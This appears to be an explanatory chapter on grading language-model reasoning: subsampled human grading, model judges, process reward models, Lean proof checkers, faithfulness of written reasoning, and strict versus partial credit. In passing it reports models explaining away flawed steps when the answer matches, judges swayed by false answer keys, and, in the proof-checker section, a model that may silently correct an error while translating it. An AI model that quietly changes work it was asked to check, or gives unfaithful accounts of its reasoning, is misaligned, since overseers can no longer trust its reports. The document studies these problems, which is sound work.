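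Grading a random subsample saves much more work, and Wang and colleagues did this for two of their three problem sets. The results are less precise, but researchers can recover some of the precision by combining the sample with automatic scores. A program can measure final-answer accuracy on the whole test at almost no cost, so people only need the sample to estimate the false-positive share.

Suppose a model gets 90% of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems right, and people find errors in 10 of 100 randomly chosen solutions with right answers. Joint accuracy is then 90% × 90% = 81%, with a margin of about ±5.5 points. If people instead graded 100 solutions drawn from the whole test, the margin would be ±7.7 points, and they would have to grade about 200 to bring it down to ±5.5.

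Researchers can also grade only some of the solutions twice. Dekoninck and colleagues double-graded about 10% of the proofs overall, and about 35% in their pilot, when the instructions were still changing. This showed how consistent the judges were with a tenth of the work of a full second reading, but it left any mistakes in the other 90% uncorrected.

If most solutions are sound, it may be better to reread only the ones that a grader has flagged. If the true false-positive share is 5%, and graders have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, one reading would flag 8.75% of the right-answer solutions. If a second grader reads just those, and a solution fails only when both find an error, the measured share drops to 3.4%. This takes about as much extra work as double-grading a random tenth of the solutions, and the result is closer to the true share. But the errors that the first grader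 missed stay hidden, and the measured share is now too low.

To make each reading faster, Dekoninck and colleagues also began showing the judges a language model's summary of possible problems, without a verdict, after several hundred proofs. The judges said the summaries made them much more efficient and better at finding errors. The researchers worried that the summaries would also bias the judges towards the model's opinion, so they compared how often the judges agreed with the same model's own grades before and after the change. They found no significant difference, but still left the summaries out of experiments in which that model chose which proofs to submit.

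Occasionally a contest's official jury does the grading. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes two undergraduate contests whose organizers allowed this for solutions by language models. The Putnam competition accepted six sets of solutions, which its jury knew came from models, and the Miklós Schweitzer competition accepted one, which its jury marked without knowing the source. This gives researchers experienced graders, and the Schweitzer jury couldn't be biased by knowing that a machine had written the proofs. But researchers can't choose the problems or the marking rules, and they can test only as many models as the organizers allow.

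## Whether machines can do the grading

Four kinds of program can grade steps: parsers, model judges, process reward models and proof checkers. But Song and colleagues had people read about 42,000 solutions because they believed that checking the reasoning "cannot be automated".

A useful test for each of them is the flawed solution to the Jayden problem, which subtracts 3 from Ernesto's age instead of adding it but still reaches the right answer, 4.

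### Parsing the steps

A parser, a program that turns text into a form a computer can process, can check a written solution if the model always words its steps the same way. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* trained a small Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122 in set phrases, such as "subtract 10 from both sides" and "divide both sides by −4", until it reaches *x* = 10. A program can read each phrase as an operation and check whether it is correct. The paper calls the resulting score "derivation accuracy", which is its version of joint accuracy.

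Because nobody has to read the solutions, the researchers could compare many versions of the model. A version that only listed its operations got 58.7% of the answers right, but 16.6% of those right answers came from wrong steps, so its joint accuracy was about 49%. A version that also wrote out the current equation after every operation got 97.3% right, with none of its right answers coming from wrong steps. When the researchers inserted random operations that the models had to undo, the share of right answers that came from wrong steps rose to as much as 35% for the first version and stayed at or below 3% for the second.

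This works because training had fixed the wording. A model that wrote "take 10 away from each side" would need another rule, and ordinary prose has too many variations to cover this way. A program can still pick out and check the equations in prose. In the Jayden solution it would find 11 − 3 = 8 and 8 / 2 = 4, which are both true. The error is in the words "in 3 years", which the program does not check.

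### Asking a language model

A model judge reads the problem and the solution and writes a verdict, so it can grade any prose. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* uses several judges, each of which checks for one type of fault. The researchers first tried a single judge that checked for every type, but it agreed poorly with human labels on a development set of 80 solutions. They then tested the specialized judges on the same set.

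They report precision, recall and F1. A positive verdict here appears to be a pass, since a judge answers "True" for a sound solution. Precision is then the share of passed solutions that really are free of the fault, and recall is the share of fault-free solutions that the judge passes. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 is 0.93, but this includes a perfect score for the judge that checks only the final answer. The four judges that check steps average 0.91. Readers can work out from the published percentages how many solutions each judge got right.

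| Judge looks for | F1 | Faulty solutions caught | Fault-free solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizing from examples | 0.91 | 36 of 42 | 37 of 38 |
| Logical gaps | 0.96 | 38 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Improper rounding | 0.96 | 37 of 39 | 40 of 41 |
| Miscalculation | 0.80 | 10 of 32 | 46 of 47 |

The first three judges did very well, but the miscalculation judge was wrong about roughly a third of the solutions it passed. It passed 68, of which 46 were free of miscalculations, for a precision of 0.68. Its F1 of 0.80 makes it look much better than it is, because F1 doesn't measure the share of faulty solutions it caught, which was only 10 of 32. A judge that passed everything would have scored 0.75. If catching a faulty solution counted as the positive verdict, the same judge's F1 would be 0.47.

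This judge combines a language model with a parser. The model picks out the numerical equations and writes a short program to test each one. The judge misses errors mainly when it fails to pick out the right equation. One solution contained the line 0.4 + 0.0294 + 1.6 = 3.1294, although the sum is 2.0294. The judge picked out a different equation, found it true, and passed the solution.

The main test's 6.8% failure rate rises to about 16% after correcting for this judge's mistakes with the same formula used for human graders. The corrected rate is very rough because the estimate of the judge's sensitivity comes from only 32 faulty solutions.

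The reported accuracies of the other three judges are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose each judge's model using the same solutions they used to measure its accuracy. The choice of model made a large difference for logical gaps, where o4-mini agreed with the human labels 96% of the time and GPT-4o mini only 65%.

Even the good judges made some mistakes. One problem asks for the smallest *C* such that *x*(*x* − *y*)(*z* − *x*) ≤ *C* for all *x*, *y* and *z* between 0 and 1. The solution assumed "without loss of generality" that *y* = *z* = 1, which isn't justified. It found that the expression then has a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −4/27, and answered 4/27. The judge for logical gaps passed the solution because the calculus was correct and complete. The answer is right (the expression reaches 4/27 at *x* = 2/3, *y* = 0, *z* = 1), but nothing in the solution supports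 it.

### Checking one step at a time

Guo and colleagues built a verifier that uses a model to check each step of a solution separately. The verifier gives the model the problem and the whole solution, and the model judges whether the step follows from what came before. Its instructions list types of error to look for, such as guessing and circular reasoning. As the strict rule requires, the solution passes only if every step does.

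With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model, this raised F1 from 75.89% to 83.39% on 204 solutions to competition problems. The cost for the whole set rose from $0.37 to $0.97. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, scored 83.26% when it read each solution all at once, but cost $9.32. A positive verdict in this study means the solution is flawed, so these F1 scores aren't comparable with those for the inequality judges.

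Most of the improvement came from the list of error types, not from checking steps separately. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82.78% with only the list added, but its score fell to 73.68% with only the solution split into steps. Splitting helped weaker judges, though. QwQ-32B went from 52.91% to 57.56% with splitting alone, to 66.67% with the list alone, and to 74.29% with both.

The overall F1 also hides large differences between sets of problems. Of the 56 solutions from OpenMathReasoning, 26 are flawed and 30 are sound. The published scores imply that the verifier caught 22 of the flawed solutions and passed 20 of the sound ones, while the same model reading each solution whole caught 16 and passed 21. That is a real improvement, although the verifier still wrongly rejected a third of the sound solutions.

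The verifier's F1 was much higher, at 97.52%, on the 62 solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That score is possible only if the verifier caught 59 flawed solutions and made three mistakes. These account for all 62 solutions, so it did not correctly pass any sound solution. A grader that failed every solution without reading it would have scored at least as well.

Yeadon and colleagues also tried step-by-step checking, and it made their judges slightly worse. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 0.637 to 0.614, where random guessing gives 0.5. Their judges couldn't see the later steps, while Guo and colleagues' judges could. False alarms also add up over many separate checks, and one of the weaker judges, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions.

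### When the answer is right

Model judges have a more serious weakness, which matters especially for strict scoring: they often pass a flawed solution if its answer is right.

Sun and colleagues measured this with the same four kinds of planted flaw they showed to people (missing premises, missing steps, shuffled steps and circular arguments). Nine models graded a larger set of 1,001 flawed solutions to school and competition problems, all of which reached the right answer. The models received the same instructions and examples as the human graders.

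All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. They passed at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and when a flawed solution had a wrong answer, they caught it at least 97.4% of the time. When the answer was right, they did much worse:

| Model | Flawed solutions with right answers that it caught |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
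| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

(People caught 74.5%, but only on the easier problems.)

The models' written reasoning suggests how this happens. The models often solved the problem first, checked that the answers matched, and then explained away flaws in the steps. One problem was to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The solution works out that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the answer as 25 without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the missing subtraction but gave full marks, reasoning that the student must have done it mentally.

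The models caught most of the circular arguments but did poorly on shuffled and missing steps. Some of these failures are disagreements about the rules, since the rules Yeadon and colleagues use could pass a solution with either fault. But the instructions told the models to mark such solutions down, so they were still wrong by that standard.

A few of the labels are also debatable. One of the "circular" solutions is for a problem about how many of 60 vehicles are trucks if there are twice as many cars as trucks. The solution is full of invented principles, but it also includes a valid check of the answer, which is that 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60 vehicles. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks because of that check.

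The flaws in solutions with wrong answers differed from those in solutions with right answers, and may have been easier to catch. To isolate the effect of the answer, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had passed and increased the final number by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models changed their verdict in 51% to 87% of cases. This shows that the answer strongly influences the verdict, but not that the models would otherwise have noticed the original flaw, because changing the answer adds a new error for them to find.

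### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step from 0 to 1, and the grader picks a rule for turning the scores into a pass or fail. Sun and colleagues failed a solution if any step scored below 0.5.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best of the tested models that only score steps, caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught 91% of the circular arguments and 49% of the missing steps. It also wrongly marked about a fifth of the sound solutions as flawed. The other models of this type caught fewer of the flawed solutions with right answers, with the lowest at 41.6%.

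One possible cause is that these models judge each step too much in isolation. When a step is missing, the next step may look fine if the model doesn't check where the numbers in that next step came from.

Another possible cause is the training data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* paid people to label steps, but many later projects generate the labels automatically to save money. They take a solution up to a given step, have a language model finish it many times, and label the step with the share of attempts that reach the right answer. The label therefore measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there, which isn't the same as whether the step is correct.

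Suppose the solution so far is "In 3 years Ernesto will be 11 − 3 = 8". A strong model might correct the mistake, or make the second mistake that cancels it. If seven out of eight attempts end with 4, the false step gets a label of 0.875. A model trained on many such labels would learn to give high scores to steps that a stronger model can recover from. Sun and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it by training a model on different labels.

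### Giving the judge the answer key

Researchers usually have an answer key and can show it to the judge. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether this helps, using eight model judges and 237 physics solutions. The judges' average balanced accuracy was 0.637 when they saw only the problem and the solution, and 0.796 when they also saw the right answer.

Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share the judges caught rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, it fell from about 52% to 44%. That drop could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement, even though the prompt warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

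A rule that ignores the steps and flags a solution only if its answer is wrong would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on these solutions. It would beat the average judge with the answer key, because 83 of the 107 flawed solutions have wrong answers, but it would miss the other 24.

The researchers then took solutions with wrong answers and gave the judges false keys that listed those same answers as correct. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. In 177 cases, a judge without the key had identified the exact step that was wrong. Judges passed only 2 of these solutions when given the true key, but 98 when given the false one. Stronger judges were no less susceptible. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions without a key and 19% with the false one.

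False keys also made the judges report errors that weren't there. When the key contradicted an error-free solution, the share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge marked a step in the middle of the solution as wrong, rather than the final answer.

Answer keys can be wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and considered the reference answer wrong or physically unsound in 16 of them. A judge given such a key is likely to fail good solutions and pass bad ones that match it.

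The evidence is weaker for natural errors than for false keys. Of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error, only 2 lacked a valid argument for the answer, so the study can't show how well judges catch the most serious false positives.

### Why strict scores come out too high

A solution with a wrong answer fails joint accuracy automatically, so the judge's reliability matters only for solutions with right answers, where it has to separate sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Judges miss the most errors in these solutions.

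Suppose a judge passes 95% of sound solutions. It catches 97% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 52% of those with right answers, which is close to GPT-5's result. If a model gets 100 answers right, 60 of them with sound reasoning, the judge passes 57 of the sound solutions (60 × 0.95) and about 19 of the flawed ones (40 × 0.48), so the model appears to have about 76 sound solutions instead of 60.

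The formula for correcting grading errors can fix this, but only if the researchers measure the judge's sensitivity on flawed solutions with right answers, which are harder to collect. If they used a mixture of flawed solutions, half with wrong answers and half with right ones, they would get a sensitivity of 74.5%. Using that figure would bring the score down from 76 to 73, still far above 60.

The strict score can also be too low. As with human graders, false alarms matter more when few right answers have flawed reasoning. At the rates above, false alarms and missed errors cancel out when about 9% of right answers are flawed, and the score is too low when the share is smaller. On hard mathematics, where several studies found false-positive shares of 30% or more, missed errors would outnumber false alarms and the score would be too high.

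### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem by applying fixed rules instead of weighing evidence. The author writes the theorem and proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if the rules allow every step. A right conclusion can't make up for a bad step, and the same proof always gets the same verdict. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal theorem is true.

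The formal theorem may still not match the problem. In the inequality problem, for example, the task is to find the largest constant *C* that a sum of three square roots never falls below, and the answer is 3√2/2, or about 2.12. Someone could state the theorem with *C* = 2, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it, because the sum is always at least 2. But the proof wouldn't solve the problem, because 2 isn't the largest such constant. A faithful statement would also have to say that no larger constant works.

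Differences between formal and everyday mathematics can cause the same trouble. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0 is true. If the author of a theorem overlooks this, the theorem may be much easier to prove than intended, or may mean something else.

A proof checker also doesn't grade the prose. The Jayden problem could be written as the formal statement (11 + 3) / 2 − 3 = 4, which Lean can prove by calculation. This confirms the answer but doesn't help judge a written solution that started with 11 − 3. Translating the solution's own equations into Lean doesn't help either, because they are true.

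To expose the error, the translation has to include what the sentence means: Ernesto's age in three years is his present age plus 3, and the solution claims that this equals 8. Lean would reject that claim. But a person or a language model has to do the translating, and a model that tries to produce a working proof may correct the mistake without flagging the change, in which case Lean's verdict would apply to the corrected argument instead of the original.

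Models can avoid translation by writing the formal proof themselves, as they do in ProofGrid. This changes the test, because a model that can solve a problem in prose may still struggle with the syntax of a formal language. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* gives this as a reason for keeping its problems in ordinary mathematical language.

Research mathematics already uses both kinds of proof. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

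For these roughly 325 papers, readers can trust the formal proof and concentrate on whether the formal theorem matches the paper's claim, which is usually much quicker to check. Someone still has to check the argument itself in the other 400 or so. Sign errors, for example, are easy to overlook in a long calculation, but a proof checker always catches them in a formal step.

### Cost, coverage and typical mistakes

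| Method | Cost | What it can grade | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Almost nothing per solution, once someone has written the rules | Solutions in a fixed format | Misses errors of meaning, or rejects unfamiliar wording |
| Model judge | About half a cent per competition solution with Gemini 2.0 Flash checking each step, or five cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro reading it whole | Any prose | Passes a flawed solution because the answer is right |
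| Process reward model | One run of a fairly small model per solution | Prose similar to its training data, mostly mathematics | Overlooks missing steps and flags sound ones |
| Proof checker | Little to run, but a formal proof can take a lot of work to write | Formal proofs | Accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement |

Only the model judge could have graded all of Song and colleagues' solutions without changes to them. A parser would have struggled with the free wording, a proof checker would have needed 42,000 translations into formal language, and a process reward model trained on mathematics might not have suited the bAbI puzzles. At the price Guo and colleagues paid per solution, checking every step with a cheap model would have cost about $200, compared with roughly $35,000 for people to read each solution once.

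The verdicts might have been good enough for much of that experiment, since Schumann and Riezler's judge agreed with people on 97% of a sample of GSM8K solutions and many of the gaps Song and colleagues found were tens of points wide. "Cannot be automated" is therefore too strong for school arithmetic. It is closer to the truth when models differ by only a few points, or when solutions to hard problems reach the right answer. In the physics study, the best judge missed more than a quarter of all flawed solutions when it worked without the key.

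People can also check the judge without reading everything. If they read 300 solutions it passed and 300 it failed, they can estimate how many verdicts of each kind are wrong, then use that to correct the score. At about three minutes each, this takes 32 hours instead of 2,200. The sample should include many solutions with right answers, and the readers shouldn't see the judge's verdict first.

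## Whether a right answer with a wrong step should count

However well people or programs grade the steps, someone still has to decide whether a right answer with a wrong step deserves any credit. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives it none. A solution counts only if the answer and every required step are right, so that scores reflect "genuine, faithful reasoning rather than coincidental correctness". In full, the argument for this choice is:

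1. A test should show what a model can do on new problems.
2. A right answer reached through a wrong step is partly luck.
3. Luck doesn't carry over to new problems.
4. So such an answer shouldn't count.

### Testing for new problems

A benchmark problem is useful only as a sample of what a model can do, and scores on familiar problems can be a poor guide to its ability. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) reports tests on altered versions of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. All the models did worse on the versions with substantial changes, and many errors came from applying a memorized technique without checking that it still fit the problem. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found much the same with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, where models repeated the standard solution to the original puzzle.

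These results also count against the strict rule. A memorized solution can be right at every step on the original problem, so it passes even if the model would fail on an altered version. New problems directly test whether the model can solve more than what it memorized, and they can be scored by matching answers alone. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), for example, adding a misleading passage to graduate economics questions lowered the chance of a right answer from 62.2% to 49.1%.

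But a lower answer score doesn't show why a model failed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines why models fail on altered GSM8K problems. For one small model, phi-2, the drop disappeared when the prompts used code, which points to weak arithmetic. For another, gemma-2b, it disappeared with a more structured prompt, which suggests that the model was losing track of which number belonged to which quantity. For two other models, memorized patterns were the only remaining explanation. Reading the steps can help separate these causes, so altered problems and step grading work better together than alone.

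### How much of it is luck

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) offers a precise way to think about luck, in which a right answer is lucky if the model would have given it even in a case where it was wrong. Each prompt in its experiment left out a fact that had two possible values, and the model could look it up. If the model answered without looking, its answer was right under one value and wrong under the other. In 21 of 64 cases the model answered without enough evidence, and 11 of those answers were right. The nearly even split comes from the design, so it isn't a natural rate of lucky answers.

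By that standard, the flawed Jayden solution is hard to classify. Its two errors cancel for any ages, so the method still works if only the ages change. But it can fail if the fraction changes. If Ernesto is 12 and Jayden will be a third of his age in three years, the right answer is 15 / 3 − 3 = 2, while the flawed method gives (12 − 3) / 3 = 3. Whether the original answer was lucky therefore depends on whether one considers changes to the ages alone or also to the fraction.

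In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified solutions in which a small Qwen model reached the right answer despite flawed reasoning. They counted 22 numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another 15 errors had no bearing on the answer, such as finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asked for the absolute value. In 21 cases, which they call "miracle steps", the right result appeared abruptly after confused or disconnected working.

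Miracle steps seem to come more from memory than from chance. When the researchers made the model answer without any working, its top 64 candidates included the right answer for 83% of the miracle-step problems and 63% of the problems with other kinds of flaw. Across four test sets, the figure ranged from 33% to 73%. One of the sets was AIME, where 64 random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time.

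A right numerical answer is weaker evidence of a right solution if the model can recall the number. People often assume that such answers are hard to get by luck. When Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to select competition problems where the right conclusion would be strong evidence of a right solution, their instructions told it to treat a numerical answer as strong evidence.

Other flawed solutions reach the right answer without luck or memory. In most of the flawed physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues found, the model repaired the error, made it while exploring, or made it in a side remark.

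### Whether flawed solutions predict failure

A direct test would separate a model's right answers into those with sound steps and those with wrong ones, then compare how often the model solves altered versions of each group's problems. No published study seems to have done exactly this.

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, comes closest. Her method turns the equations in a solution into a small program, changes one number in the problem, and compares the program's result with the model's own answer to the changed problem. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for baking, and she sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and 4, doubled the result and got 82. With a price of $5, this method gives 205, but the model answered 450. (The right answers are 18 and 45.)

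Of 847 solutions, 31.6% had the right answer. Among those whose method matched the model's answer to the changed problem, 60.6% did, so applying a method consistently is a good sign that the answer is right. But the test rejected 45.5% of the solutions with right answers, and it measured consistency rather than whether the steps were sound. The model, Llama 2 7B, was also old and solved only 27.8% of the GSM8K test problems on its first attempt.

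Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both sides in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. Some models learned from valid solutions. Others learned from solutions with the opening (about 21% of the text) scrambled, from solutions to unrelated problems, or from answers alone.

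| Solutions used in training | Right answers, up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Valid, with a scrambled opening | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on unrelated solutions supports the argument from luck. It got most short problems right while writing steps that belonged to other problems, but on longer problems it did little better than always answering 0, which would score about 15%. The model trained on scrambled openings is a counterexample. Like the first model, it never wrote a valid solution and would get a strict score of 0, yet its success carried over to longer problems just as well as that of the model trained on valid solutions.

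Even the model trained on valid solutions wrote more invalid ones as problems got longer. The share of its right answers that had invalid solutions rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. In this case, flawed steps became common as the model became unreliable, but that doesn't show that the flawed solutions were the least likely to generalize.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* describes a similar trade-off in models that solve equations. The version that only listed its operations scored only about two points higher than a model that gave the answer directly, and its accuracy fell quickly on longer problems. The version that also wrote out each equation stayed accurate until problems were longer than any in its training. But when the researchers gave each step a 30% chance of being replaced, the first version got 428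 answers right and the second only 190, because the first version's answers depended less on the written steps.

Flawed solutions can also be useful for training. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that models trained only on solutions with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on solutions with right ones. But *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that training on reasoning written with the answer already known cut one model's AIME score by more than half, though the training data also lacked comparable mathematics, which probably contributed. A model may learn more from a failed attempt than from an argument constructed to fit a known answer.

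If flawed solutions carry over less often than sound ones, they deserve less credit, but not necessarily none. Let *J* be the share of problems with a right answer and sound steps, and *L* the share with a right answer and a wrong step. Suppose the model would solve an altered version with probability *s* in the first group and *f* in the second. Leaving aside the problems it first got wrong, its score on the altered versions would be

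*J* × *s* + *L* × *f*

If a sound solution earns one point, a flawed one should therefore earn *f*/*s* of a point. Joint accuracy assumes that this ratio is 0, and final-answer accuracy assumes that it is 1. If *s* were 90% and *f* were 45%, a flawed solution should earn half a point. Measuring *f* would settle much of the argument. It would probably be low for solutions that reach the right answer by numerical coincidence, and close to *s* for those whose only error is a false side remark.

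### Steps that may not have produced the answer

The argument from luck also assumes that the written steps produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. If they didn't, checking the steps may not reveal whether the model reached the answer by luck or by a sound process.

*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) gives an example in which a model answered A to a question about a star, reasoning that the star had exhausted its hydrogen and become cooler. When the researchers rewrote the reasoning to say that the star had gained hydrogen and become hotter, the model still chose A.

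In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models more systematically. They inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer into the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. A model counted as faithful only if its reasoning and answer agreed, both with and without the inserted argument, unless it explained the change in its position. The inserted argument also had to change either the model's answer or the conclusion of its reasoning.

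The models failed in 49.7% of cases, with failures concentrated in areas such as mathematics and code. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the researchers found little connection between accuracy and faithfulness. The second condition seems too harsh, because a model that rejects the bad argument and keeps its right answer would fail. But most failures came from reasoning that disagreed with the answer, so this probably isn't the main reason the models failed.

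Training can make a model's answers depend more on its reasoning steps. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose training supervised both the reasoning and the result. The paper reports that altering this model's analysis of a chess position changed its predictions much more than it did for a comparison model.

Readers often can't examine the reasoning, because many products show only a summary of it. Jones, in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a system safety mailing list, prefers DeepSeek and Kimi for mathematics because they show their reasoning, which lets him see how they interpreted his question and what they simplified. He finds that ChatGPT and Grok often just give an answer. A grader who sees only a summary can't tell whether a missing step was left out of the reasoning or only out of the summary.

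One reply is that a student, referee or auditor relies on the written solution, not on the computation behind it. If a step is false, the student may learn it and the auditor may approve it. This argument for strict scoring doesn't depend on whether the model got the answer by luck or whether the written steps reflect its computation, because it treats the score as a measure of the written solution's quality.

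The drawback is that the score no longer supports claims about how the model reasons. Puduppully and colleagues similarly note that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its written solution is invalid. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* goes too far in calling the reasoning that passes its strict test "faithful", because the test can check only whether the steps are right.

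### Small slips, long solutions and partial credit

Under the strict rule, a proof with one harmless slip and complete nonsense both score 0. Olympiad markers score each problem out of seven points. A complete proof with a small slip usually loses a point or so, and useful progress earns a point or two.

Suppose one model writes six nearly perfect proofs that each earn 6 out of 7 points, and another writes three perfect proofs and three worthless ones. The first gets 36 points out of 42 and the second gets 21, but under the strict rule the first scores 0% and the second 50%. The first model is more useful to someone who can fix small mistakes, and the second may be better for someone who needs a finished proof, provided they can tell which three are correct.

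*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports on 480 attempts at abstract pattern puzzles, in which a model judge scored the reasoning separately from the answer. In 38% of the attempts, either a right answer came from flawed reasoning or a wrong answer followed a sound understanding of the puzzle. Joint accuracy gives 0 in both cases, although the two faults probably need different remedies.

The strict rule can also reward shorter solutions. If each step is 98% reliable, adding five optional checks to a five-step solution lowers its chance of being error-free from 90% to 82%, even though the checks may help the reader. The incentive is strongest under a convention like Yeadon and colleagues', which counts a false aside as an error but not an omitted derivation.

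How much a model writes may depend simply on its training examples. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal solutions. Two models that are equally reliable at each step could therefore get different strict scores. (It doesn't follow that long solutions fail because they are long. *ProcessBench* notes that incorrect solutions usually have more steps, but also that harder problems lead models to write more.)

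*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* requires every step of a reference solution, which removes the reward for leaving steps out. But this requirement could fail a sound solution that uses different steps.

Average step accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it rewards padding. A solution with one wrong step out of four scores 75%, and adding six trivial but true steps raises this to 90%. *StepMathAgent* (2025) limits one kind of undeserved credit by giving 0 to steps that are correct in themselves but follow from an earlier error, though trivial steps before the error would still count.

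Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, avoid rewarding padding in another way. They train a second model to predict the right answer from an unfinished solution, and score each step by how much it helps:

score of a step = log(probability of the right answer after the step) − log(probability before it)

If a step raises the probability from 20% to 60%, it scores log 3, or about 1.1. A trivial step scores about 0. But the score measures progress towards the answer, not whether the step is true. In the flawed Jayden solution, "Half of 8 is 4" would probably score well because it produces the right number.

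A marking scheme for each problem deals with both padding and omission, because points depend on establishing particular results, but someone has to write the scheme. Mang and colleagues used such schemes to reward a model during training, then tested it strictly. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model found at least one sound solution to 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% for a model rewarded only for right answers. Miracle steps fell by 71%. Partial credit can therefore be useful in training even when the final test is strict.

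### Looking up a number, teaching a child, publishing a proof

Someone who only wants a number needs to know how often the answer is right. Final-answer accuracy measures this, as long as the test asks for a number instead of offering options. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, joint accuracy would have understated the models' usefulness to that person by about 10 points.

Lucky answers still matter to this user, who can't tell them from wrong ones. The remedy is to check the answer. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, a program made the model look up the missing evidence, which corrected all ten unsupported wrong answers and left the eleven lucky ones unchanged.

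Joint accuracy is a better guide for teaching a child, because the child will reuse the method. A pupil who learns to subtract 3 from Ernesto's age will get the right answer when Jayden is half as old, but not when he is a third as old. The grading should also penalize leaving out steps that the child needs to see, which many versions of the strict rule don't do.

A tutor must also understand the child's mistakes, and none of the scores for written solutions measures that. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes cases where a tutor based on GPT-4 solved a problem but missed the first wrong step in someone else's solution, and others where it failed to solve the problem but graded the solution correctly.

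Models can also struggle to reconstruct a student's thinking. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), a model had to produce reasoning that could explain a student's wrong answer of 36. It solved the problem correctly, got 18, and then changed the calculation without justification to reach 36. That reasoning would not help a teacher see what the student had misunderstood. A model being considered as a tutor therefore needs a separate test of how well it diagnoses errors.

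When the task is to write a proof, the argument itself is the answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that mathematicians typically reject a numerically correct result if it was derived by faulty reasoning. Final-answer accuracy is therefore of little use for proofs. The strict rule comes closest to a referee's standard, as long as it penalizes important gaps and excuses easily repaired slips.

A referee also has to check that the proof answers the original question, because, as Jones warns, models sometimes replace it with an easier one. But a mathematician who is still looking for an approach may get more from an attempt that fails at the last step than from a short, correct proof of something easier, so partial credit is the more informative score for that purpose.
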